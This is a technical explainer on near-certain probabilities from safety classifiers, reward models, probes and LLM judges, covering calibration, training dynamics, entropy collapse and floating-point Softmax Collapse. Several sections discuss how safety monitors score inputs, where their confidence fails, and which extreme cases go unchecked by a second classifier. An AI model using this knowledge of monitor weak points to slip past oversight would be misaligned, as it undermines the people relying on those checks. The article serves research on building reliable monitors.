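# Near-certain probabilities from classifiers, reward models and language models

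## What is a near-certain output?

A near-certain output is a predicted probability very close to 0 or 1, such as 0.9998 or 0.0003. Engineers also call such outputs saturated. They are common in filters that block dangerous requests to language models, reward models used in training, and language models that grade other models' answers. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. On one set of test prompts, most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

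Many near-certain predictions are correct. But a probability of 0.9998 implies an error rate of two in ten thousand, and few developers have ten thousand labelled cases to check this. A probability so close to 1 also barely changes when the input changes, which matters to anyone who uses it as a training signal, and a computer working at low precision may store it as exactly 1.

### From logit to probability

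The simplest source of near-certain probabilities is a probe, a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) as input. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained a probe on the activations of GPT-2, a small and old language model, using most of a set of 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. The probe gave a friendly remark about a recipe a toxicity score of 0.025 and an insult a score of 0.991. The software cut off GPT-2's reply to the insult after one token.

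A probe of this kind first computes a weighted sum of the activations. That sum is the logit, written z, and it can be any number, however large or small. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Positive logits give higher probabilities and negative logits give lower ones. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, so with two classes the logit is the log-odds. Khatri's insult, at 0.991, has odds of about 110 to 1 and a logit of 4.7, while the recipe comment has a logit of −3.7. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

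*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement at Google DeepMind, which uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes the probe's logit through a sigmoid and compares the result with a threshold. A monitor is any classifier that raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold.

A guard model arrives at its probability by way of words. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those logits into probabilities that sum to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

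p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

To get a chance of harm out of this, Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the label tokens and apply the softmax to those. With the two labels "unsafe" and "safe", dividing top and bottom by e^(z_unsafe) turns the softmax into a sigmoid:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

So the gap between two logits corresponds to the single logit in a probe. With more than two options, the matching quantity is the logit margin, which is the logit of the favoured answer minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. This margin equals the log-odds of the favoured answer.

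The two-label formula ignores the probability a model puts on all other words. Suppose a model puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 0.03% on "safe", and the remaining 97% on other words. The formula returns 0.99, a near-certain output, even though the model would probably have written neither label. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-label formula throughout, but also keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

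A classifier's design can also limit how extreme its outputs get. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) builds a guard that measures how closely a response resembles two small sets of learned reference vectors, one safe and one harmful. The similarities have a fixed range, so the logit stays between −10 and 10, and the guard's estimated probability of harm cannot exceed about 0.99995.

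A general-purpose language model can give a verdict in the same way, without training as a classifier. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, have a model solve a mathematics problem and then ask it whether the solution is correct. They add up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes", do the same for "no", and calculate the share of the total that belongs to "yes". They prefer this share to the one-word verdict because the verdict alone leaves many answers tied.

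### Comparing two responses

Reward models score responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards answers that people prefer. The training data usually consist of pairs in which a person chose one response over the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard version from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A is 99 times as strong as B, A wins 99% of the time. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

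P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the preference probability, and the reward difference is its logit.

Skywork released two reward models in 2024 and gives a worked example of their scoring. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and shares the rest equally among herself and her two siblings. One response gives the right answer, 3 apples each, while the other leaves Jane out of the sharing and gives 4. The 8-billion-parameter model scores the right response 13.7 and the wrong one −9.2. The 27-billion-parameter model scores them 0.56 and −8.5.

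The smaller model's reward difference is 22.9, which the sigmoid converts to a chance of about 1 in 8.6 billion that a judge would prefer the wrong answer. The larger model's difference is 9.1, which gives a chance of about 1 in 8,600. Both models rank the pair correctly, and it is hard to imagine a set of human comparisons that could show which probability is more accurate.

As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, so only differences between rewards carry information. Putting a single reward through the sigmoid therefore doesn't give the probability that the answer is good. For example, the larger model's score of 0.56 for a plainly correct answer would become 0.64, which has no meaning.

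Probes and reward models commonly learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a yes-or-no label y, equal to 1 or 0, the loss on one example is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. For a reward model it is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.105 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.0001 if it gives 0.9999. If the model gives 0.9999 to the wrong label, the loss is 9.2, which is almost exactly the logit of 0.9999.

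### What another nine claims

| Logit | Probability | Odds | Claimed chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The increases in the probability column shrink from 0.09 to 0.009 to 0.0009, but each one cuts the implied error in the last column tenfold. The logit column shows these cuts as nearly equal steps of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. At a million requests a day, the last step reduces the number of wrong verdicts from a thousand to a hundred a day, provided the probabilities are accurate.

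The logit scale also shows how much evidence each step would take. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so it adds to the logit. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes evidence about ten times as likely to appear if a message is harmful as if it is harmless, while moving the same distance in probability from 0.5 to 0.5009 takes almost no evidence.

Averaging logits can give a different probability from averaging probabilities directly. Lambert describes a reward model that produces a logit at every token of a solution for whether the whole solution is correct. The model averages these logits and then applies the sigmoid. If two tokens have logits of 9.2 and 0, the average logit is 4.6, which gives a probability of 0.99. The tokens' separate probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.5, which average to 0.75.

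### One number, three uses

People use these scores as probabilities, rankings and training signals, and a score can be good for one purpose but bad for another.

A score used as a probability needs to be calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Under Liu and colleagues' formal condition, a fraction p of all predictions made with confidence p should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the label the model chose, so a 0.02 chance of harm is a confidence of 0.98 in "safe". Khatri did not evaluate the calibration of the probe that produced the 0.991 score. The probe classified about 78% of 300 held-out comments correctly. It may well do better than that on the comments it scores above 0.99, but we can't tell how much better from the overall accuracy.

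A ranking needs much less. Gulati and Wunder consider a developer who can review only a fixed number of answers and picks those with the lowest scores. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves that choice the same. The order does have to be good among the lowest scores, though. For one of their models on grade-school mathematics, a probe and the yes/no score ranked answers about equally well overall, and their test could not establish a difference. But when the developer could review only 5% of answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the yes/no score did.

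Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all six overconfident. Dividing each model's logits by a single fitted number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but didn't change the labels or the order of the items by confidence. The correction therefore made the outputs more accurate as probabilities but no more useful for ranking items for review.

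Calibration doesn't make a monitor useful either. If half the items in a pool are harmful, a monitor that returns 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, a milder case from Hu's results, had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking but still missed 54% of the harmful items.

When a developer trains a model against a score, better responses need to get noticeably higher scores. The sigmoid is steepest where the probability is 0.5 and almost flat where it is near 0 or 1. Raising the logit by 0.1 from 0 increases the probability by 0.025, but the same change from 9.2 increases it by only 0.00001.

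In a made-up example of the three uses, a monitor scores four replies for harm. It gives the two harmful replies 0.9999 and 0.999, and the two harmless ones 0.99 and 0.98. These scores rank the replies correctly, and a threshold of 0.995 separates the two groups exactly. But they are badly wrong as probabilities, since even the harmless replies get at least a 98% chance of being harmful. They would also make a poor training signal, because a language model that learned to replace the second reply with the third would go from harmful to harmless while the monitor's score fell by only 0.009.

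Subtracting 5.75 from each of the four logits changes the probabilities to 0.97, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.13. The ranking is the same, but the numbers are now believable as probabilities, and the second and third replies differ by 0.52. The monitor has no new information about the replies, because these differences were already in the logits. The sigmoid had compressed them into the top 0.02 of the probability scale.

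### When the input really is that clear

A near-certain output can be appropriate. The apple problem has one right answer, so a reward model that gave the wrong answer a 20% chance of being preferred would be a worse model. If one in ten thousand comments like the recipe remark is toxic, the calibrated score is 0.0001, and a cautious-looking score of 0.05 overstates the risk by a factor of 500. Where harmful requests are rare and mostly unlike ordinary ones, a good monitor should return scores close to 0 for almost all requests.

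Systems can save a lot of money by acting on such scores. Kramár and colleagues use their probe's answer when its score is very high or very low, and send the rest of the cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more expensive classifier. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. This works only if the probe is seldom wrong at the extremes, because no second classifier checks those cases.

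## Why do models become near-certain, and what does that do to training?

Probes and reward models usually learn from labels of exactly 1 or 0. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1 or 0, so training keeps pushing the logits further from zero. Language models also become near-certain because developers train them in ways that concentrate probability on a few tokens, and because many of them write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

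### The push of a hard label

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each proportional to the slope (the gradient) of the loss. For cross-entropy with a label y of 1 or 0, the slope with respect to the probability is

dL/dp = (p − y) / (p(1 − p))

The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes cancels p(1 − p) and leaves the gradient on the logit:

dL/dz = p − y

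If the label is 1, this gradient is negative at every finite logit, so every step raises the logit. The steps get smaller as p approaches 1, but they never stop. The softmax behaves the same way. The gradient on the correct option's logit is that option's probability minus 1, and the gradient on any other option's logit is that option's probability.

The logit z grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to 1 − p, which is close to e^(−z) once z is large. It therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the logit, which adds one more nine to the probability, for example from 0.99 to 0.999.

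Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this happens to a whole linear classifier if its training data are separable, meaning that some set of weights gives every training example a logit with the correct sign. Doubling those weights doubles every logit and lowers the loss on every example. If an example's correct class has probability 0.9, doubling the weights raises it to 0.988 and cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises it. During training, the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

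Logits also grow for new examples, including those the model misclassifies. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data (epochs). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 as it became much more confident in its remaining mistakes. If nearly all of the final loss comes from the misclassified images, their average loss is about 13, which is the loss for giving the correct class a probability of about 2 in a million.

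They conclude that developers should decide when to stop training by watching the held-out error rate instead of the held-out loss. This is good advice only if the model will be used for its labels and not its probabilities.

Separability is common in large models. A probe that reads 4,096 activations and learns from 1,000 examples can almost always fit every label, including the wrong ones. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier makes some errors. They proved that a classifier trained to convergence has an unbounded expected loss on new data, and that its probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If training stops at the right moment, both problems disappear as the amount of data grows. In their simulation,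 with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate on new data also rose once the classifier had fitted every label, so stopping early can improve accuracy too. However, the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which developers don't know.

A model trained on hard labels can still learn intermediate probabilities if it sees the same input with different labels. If nine in ten copies of a message carry the label "harmful", the gradients balance at a probability of 0.9. Inputs that appear only once or twice are the ones that push the model to extremes. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 strings from an artificial language in which the true probability of each ending was known. Many contexts were rare, and in a context that appears once, each ending has an observed frequency of exactly 0 or 1. In early epochs,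 GPT-2's predictions for rare contexts stayed close to the average for similar contexts. With more training, they moved towards each context's own observed frequencies, which tended to be more extreme than the true probabilities. The predictions matched the true probabilities best at epoch 11 and got worse after that.

### Post-training concentrates the probabilities

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict ordinary text. It leaves a good deal of uncertainty, because most sentences could continue in many ways. Researchers measure this uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible next tokens. The entropy is 1.79 nats for an even choice among six tokens, and 0.02 nats for a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.997 and 0.003.

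Developers then post-train the model on example answers, on human preferences and by reinforcement learning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 1.74 nats on web text and 0.02 nats on its own chat replies. Because these texts differ in kind and formatting as well as author, G. and Lindsey also measured entropy on the model's own answers and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Entropy was still lowest on the model's own answers. Without post-training, the model showed almost no such difference.

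Checkpoints from each stage of OLMo-3's training show that the effect appeared after training on example answers, and that preference training and reinforcement learning extended it. This matters for judges and guard models that write an explanation before their verdict, because the verdict directly follows text the model itself wrote.

Reinforcement learning lowers entropy fairly directly. The model samples several responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of every token in the responses that scored above average. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed by theory and experiment that tokens in these responses account for most of the fall in entropy. Even tokens that are already near-certain contribute. Each has a tiny gradient, but a long response may contain thousands of them. When *UloRL* (2025) excluded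 from training the tokens in successful responses that already had a probability above 0.99, entropy stopped falling and began to rise.

Probability also becomes more concentrated in the first token of a reply, where many developers read a verdict. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that first-token entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning and ended up lower after training on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones.

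Low entropy is a problem when it doesn't track correctness. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gave to its correct and incorrect solutions. Before reinforcement learning, correct solutions generally had higher probabilities. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's probabilities became less useful for spotting its mistakes even though it got better at mathematics.

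*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) used a different test, comparing a model's entropy with its loss on human-written text, which should be equal. Models without post-training had too much entropy, so lowering it somewhat is a correction. But instruction tuning lowered entropy while raising the loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

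It seems a model can become more skilled without losing entropy. Jin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept entropy near its starting level, and the model did better on a competition mathematics test than the one whose entropy had collapsed.

### The verdict token as a transcript

When a language model reasons before giving a verdict, its reasoning has often already determined that verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, encountered this while studying language models that check factual claims against evidence. The models chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence. Xu used the token probabilities to check whether "conflicting" had been a close competitor when a model wrongly chose "supported" or "refuted".

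Xu first restricted the model to a single letter, with no reasoning before it. The other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or between about 1 in 26 billion and 1 in 10 trillion. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The log-probabilities therefore mostly reflect what kind of token can follow at that point, and shouldn't be read as the model's odds against the other verdicts. A developer who applied a softmax to the four letters alone would still get a probability of almost 1 for the chosen letter.

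Xu then returned to the original prompt, where the model writes its reasoning before the verdict, and measured the probability of the verdict word. Over 279 responses, the median probability was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of those responses, the model had chosen a direction although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and in none of the 57 was "conflicting" among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu suggests that the model has already decided by the end of its reasoning, and the verdict word only repeats that decision. If so, the probability is accurate as a prediction of the next word but doesn't measure how likely the verdict is to be correct.

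Some of these models could recognise the conflict when asked about it. Xu took the cases where GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen a direction, gave each model the same evidence in a fresh conversation, and asked whether it pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes and quoted evidence for each side in 29 of 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. This doesn't show that they had recognised the conflict while writing the original verdict.

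Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the transcription account directly in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 cases in which a model's answer already appeared in its reasoning, blanked out every mention of the answer, and recalculated the answer's probability. They then scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.14 with the reasoning intact and 0.48 with the answer blanked out. Blanking out the same number of random words instead raised it only to 0.21. Without any reasoning, the score was 0.50. Mentions of the answer therefore caused most of the drop in score on this dataset. On a mathematics dataset, blanking out random words also did a lot of harm, so the result there is harder to interpret.

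Welch and colleagues report that the inflation affects right and wrong answers about equally. But *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that language models' confidence rose most when the answer was wrong.

Probability theory explains where the uncertainty has gone. The chance that a model gives a certain verdict is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might have written:

P(verdict | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(verdict | question, r)

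The probability of the verdict token after one line of reasoning r is conditional on r, so it leaves out how likely the model was to produce that reasoning. Suppose a guard model reasons ten times about the same message, concludes "unsafe" seven times and "safe" three times, and gives each verdict word a probability of 0.9999. Each run looks certain, but the model's overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7.

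This is why counting verdicts over several runs is more reliable than using the answer's probability from one run. On a set of visual mathematics problems, Welch and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the separation score of the answer's probability from 0.43 to 0.22 and raised that of agreement among ten sampled answers from 0.35 to 0.68. Measuring agreement this way takes ten runs instead of one. It also measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer still shows high agreement.

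Asking a model for its verdict without reasoning sometimes makes it less certain. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses. The standard deviation of its verdict probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Accuracy was also slightly higher without reasoning, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Smaller models were less accurate without reasoning on the same task, and one fell from 70% to 49%.

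A verdict taken from a judge model's first token can also be meaningless. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three judge models from the Qwen3 family did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a first-token verdict on those pairs mostly returned whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses flipped the forced verdict in 90% of cases, compared with 48% when the judge could write out its answer.

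Reasoning makes the probability of the answer token a less reliable measure of confidence, but it doesn't necessarily make models worse at judging their own reliability. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and found that the confidence the reasoning models stated in words was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. A model's activations may also contain useful information that its answers don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that on one set of human preferences, probes on judges' activations were 76% accurate, compared with 63% for the judges' own verdicts. But the probes had the advantage of being fitted to labelled preferences, and on a harder benchmark they were only about three points more accurate than the verdicts.

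### What happens to the gradient

Near-certainty has a different effect on training depending on the loss. Some developers use the squared error, (p − y)², in place of cross-entropy. Its slope with respect to the probability is 2(p − y), and multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid gives

dL/dz = 2(p − y)p(1 − p)

Here nothing cancels the factor p(1 − p), so the gradient is close to zero whenever the prediction is near-certain, whether it is right or wrong. The table gives both gradients for an example whose true label is 1.

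| Logit | Probability | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.9999 | −0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −0.00000002 |

In the top row, the model is almost certain and wrong. Cross-entropy's gradient is close to its maximum, while squared error's is about 5,000 times smaller. If gradient descent acted directly on this logit with a step size of 0.1, raising the probability to 0.5 would take about 100 steps with cross-entropy and about 50,000 with squared error. The actual ratio will differ because real training adjusts weights that many examples share, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients. The same factor p(1 − p) also causes problems in reinforcement learning when the reward is a probability.

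The case in the bottom row is usually harmless. The model has learned the example, and the example's gradient is close to zero, so more of each update comes from examples the model still gets wrong. A spam filter that gives an obvious scam a 0.9999 probability of being spam has almost nothing more to learn from it.

This becomes a problem if the label is wrong. Once a model has fitted a harmful request mislabelled "harmless" at a logit of −9.2, further training on that label changes almost nothing, and the loss is low despite the error. If someone later corrects the label, the example moves to the top row, where cross-entropy produces a strong correction and squared error produces almost none.

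Near-certainty is also a problem when inputs with the same correct label differ in ways that matter. A vague dangerous request and one with detailed instructions carry the same label, so once a monitor gives both a probability of 0.9999, it can't learn from the labels which is worse. Reward models have a related problem when they learn from pairs with an apparently certain winner.

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tested whether a model can still learn from problems when all its attempts earn the same reward for correctness. They took arithmetic problems that a small language model had solved in all eight of its attempts, ranked the correct solutions from lowest to highest token entropy, and trained the model to prefer those with lower entropy. Its first-attempt success rate on problems of this type rose from 10.6% to 29.3%, while training it to imitate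 correct solutions raised the rate to 19.4%.

The ranking has to be good for the training to help. On grade-school word problems, the same training method reduced the model's success rate from 67.8% to 55.4% when the model ranked its own solutions by judging them in pairs.

### Why a few wrong labels can dominate late training

Suppose a training set has 10,000 messages, ten of them with the wrong label, and late in training the model gives the true class of every message a probability of 0.9999. Under cross-entropy, the 9,990 correctly labelled messages each have a gradient of about 0.0001 in size, which adds up to about 1. The ten mislabelled messages each have a gradient of almost 1, which adds up to almost 10. The mislabelled messages therefore account for about 91% of the total size of the gradients, although they are only 0.1% of the data.

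The effect of the mislabelled messages depends on the model's capacity. If the model can't tell them from ordinary ones, the gradients balance at a probability of 0.999, and the wrong labels only limit its confidence. A model with thousands of adjustable weights can usually single out each of the ten by some feature, such as a rare word, and will learn to give those messages the wrong class. It may then misclassify new messages that contain the same rare word.

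Mislabelled examples continue to influence the model even after it has fitted them. Soudry and colleagues showed that late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially with its logit. An example at a logit of 5 has about 150 times the gradient of one at a logit of 10. Mislabelled messages tend to be among the closest, since most similar messages have the opposite label. The final position of the boundary therefore depends heavily on the examples with the least reliable labels.

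Squared error gives much more protection against mislabelled messages. A mislabelled message that the model confidently contradicts has less than a thousandth of the gradient of a message at 0.5, whereas under cross-entropy it has twice as much. But a correctly labelled message that the model gets just as badly wrong has the same gradient as a mislabelled one, so squared error also suppresses useful corrections. Neither loss distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to read the messages with the highest losses to find out which labels are wrong. It is best to do this before the model has fitted them, while their losses are still high.

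## What do rounding and truncation do to a probability close to 1?

With a hard label, the gradient p − y never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so training keeps raising the logit. But computers store only a limited number of digits, so they round a probability close enough to 1 to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and the stored number is the same whether the model gave the other answer a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Commercial APIs can also discard information about small probabilities by returning only the most likely tokens.

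### Why leading nines cost more than leading zeros

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. With three significant digits, 0.0000123 is stored exactly as 1.23 × 10^(−5), because the exponent accounts for the leading zeros. One minus that number is 0.9999877, which needs seven digits, so with only three it rounds to 1.00.

Computers do the same with binary digits. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the rounding error of the common formats, which determines the limits below. Two of these formats, bf16 and fp16, use 16 bits per number. Developers often train language models in bf16, which covers a wider range of sizes than fp16 but has fewer significant digits.

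| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest value below 1 | Smallest nonzero chance of error left by that value | Smallest positive number at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.99609375 | 1 in 256 | 1.2 × 10^(−38) |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.99951172 | 1 in 2,048 | 6.1 × 10^(−5) |
| fp32 | 24 | 0.99999994 | 1 in 16.8 million | 1.2 × 10^(−38) |

In bf16, any probability above about 0.998 rounds up to 1. If a guard model gives a message P(unsafe) = 0.99999, bf16 and fp16 both store it as exactly 1. All three formats can represent P(safe) = 0.00001, with a slight loss of accuracy in fp16. Anyone who stores only the rounded P(unsafe) and later subtracts it from 1 gets P(safe) = 0 and infinite log-odds.

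Rounding can also erase the ranking between scores by making them equal. The earlier monitor gave four replies harm scores of 0.9999, 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98. In bf16, the top two both become 1. If the monitor had stored the chance that each reply is harmless (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02), all four would have stayed distinct. Gulati and Wunder found that the 1,319 yes/no scores from one of their models took only 137 distinct values. Such repetition matters when a threshold falls among tied scores.

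### Softmax Collapse

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that this kind of rounding can stop a model from learning, and named the problem Softmax Collapse. It comes from how software libraries calculate the softmax. They first subtract the largest logit from all the logits, because e^z is too large for fp32 once z exceeds about 88. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and turns the largest exponential into e^0 = 1. If the correct answer has the largest logit, and its logit margin is m, the other answers' exponentials add up to e^(−m), so the softmax denominator is 1 + e^(−m).

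Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, works out when the second term disappears. In a format with b significant binary digits, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b). The computer rounds to the nearest number it can store, so adding less than half of that gap to 1 leaves 1. This happens when e^(−m) < 2^(−b), or

m > b ln 2

The limit is 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in fp32 and 36.7 in fp64. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found the same limits in experiments and call them precision cliffs. The bf16 cliff is at a probability of only about 0.996.

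Once the margin m is large enough that 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1, the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) becomes ln 1 = 0. The correct answer's probability becomes 1, and the gradient on its logit becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient on each wrong answer's logit equals that answer's probability, which is close to 0 and can still be stored. In fp32 it stays above zero until the margin reaches about 88. The gradients on all the logits should add up to zero, but they now add up to a positive number. Training keeps lowering the wrong answers' logits but no longer raises the correct answer's.

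Barron and colleagues give the example of the logits z = [9, −9, −9], where the first answer is correct. Subtracting 9 from each logit gives the two wrong answers exponentials of e^(−18), or 1.52 × 10^(−8), each. Their sum is e^(−m) = 3.05 × 10^(−8), so the margin m is 17.3, just past the point where softmax in fp32 returns a probability of exactly 1.

| | Standard code in fp32 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
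| Loss | 0 | 3.05 × 10^(−8) |
| Gradient on the correct logit | 0 | −3.05 × 10^(−8) |
| Gradient on each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10^(−8) | 1.52 × 10^(−8) |
| Sum of the three gradients | 3.05 × 10^(−8) | 0 |

### The repair

The repair is to leave the largest term out of the sum, so that the computer never adds a tiny number to 1:

s = Σ_{j ≠ max} e^(z_j − z_max)

ln p_k = (z_k − z_max) − log1p(s)

The standard library function log1p calculates ln(1 + s) accurately even when s is tiny. Blanchard and colleagues had already published this method in 2019. They added that it is safe to form 1 + s when calculating the probabilities themselves, since a tiny s hardly changes them. That is true, but if a probability has rounded to 1, a gradient that subtracts 1 from it becomes 0.

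For training, Barron and colleagues write the loss in terms of the margin, using the function softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), and rearrange the gradient on the correct logit:

L = softplus(−m)

dL/dz_correct = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

Standard code calculates the gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1. If this is rearranged as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), the denominator may still round to 1, but the numerator keeps the small value e^(−m). For a probe with a single logit z, the loss is softplus(−z) if the label is 1 and softplus(z) if it is 0.

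None of this lets fp32 store a probability between 0.99999994 and 1. What the repair preserves is the log-probability, the loss and the gradient.

Mathematically equal formulas can give different results in code. The first published version of Barron and colleagues' code calculated softplus(ln s), which equals log1p(s). Maaz ran automated tests and found that when every other logit is so low that s is 0, the code takes the logarithm of 0 and returns NaN ("not a number") gradients. This would happen in ordinary language models, because the first token can attend only to itself and the software sets its other attention logits to minus infinity. Barron and colleagues corrected the code. They think an AI agent introduced the bug while simplifying the code for the paper, and say their experiments used a version without it.

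### Loss spikes under Adam

Most of the evidence on Softmax Collapse comes from studies of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Accuracy on new examples stopped improving when the collapse began, and this happened earlier in fp32 than in fp64. When they deliberately set the correct answer's gradient to zero, learning stopped in much the same way.

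Long training runs of this kind also have sudden jumps in the loss, which researchers call slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced them to the same rounding error combined with the Adam optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, plus a small constant ε:

step = η × (average gradient) / (usual size + ε)

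where η is the learning rate. Once every training example is past the cliff, the gradients are tiny and the estimate of their usual size shrinks to match. Then a few examples slip back below the cliff, and the gradients on their correct logits jump from zero to about 10^(−7). That is very small, but about 40 times the average that Adam had adjusted to. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the typical change to a weight in the last layer rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004 in one step. So many weights moved at once that the predictions became almost random.

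Examples fall back below the threshold partly because of the collapse itself. Since the gradients no longer sum to zero, each step moves the last layer's average weights opposite to its average input activations. The activations then drift away from the weights, and the two drifts reinforce each other until some examples lose their margin. Weight decay can also pull examples back below the threshold.

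The experiments support this explanation well. Calculating only the loss in fp64 removed the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to sum to zero. Spikes appeared in all 20 runs with four kinds of image classifier. A fifth kind, ResNet18, had none, apparently because the probability left on wrong answers shrank too quickly for the drifts to build up.

### How far the margin grows

Logits would grow forever under plain gradient descent on separable data, but weight decay can stop them. Barron and colleagues work out where. Training comes to rest when Adam's step for each weight θ cancels the decay:

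g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

where g is the gradient and λ is the strength of the decay. As long as g is much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so a gradient of 10^(−6) moves the weight as far as a gradient of 1. Once g falls well below ε, the fraction is about g/ε and shrinks along with the gradient. The gradient is proportional to e^(−m), so the two forces balance when e^(−m) is roughly ε:

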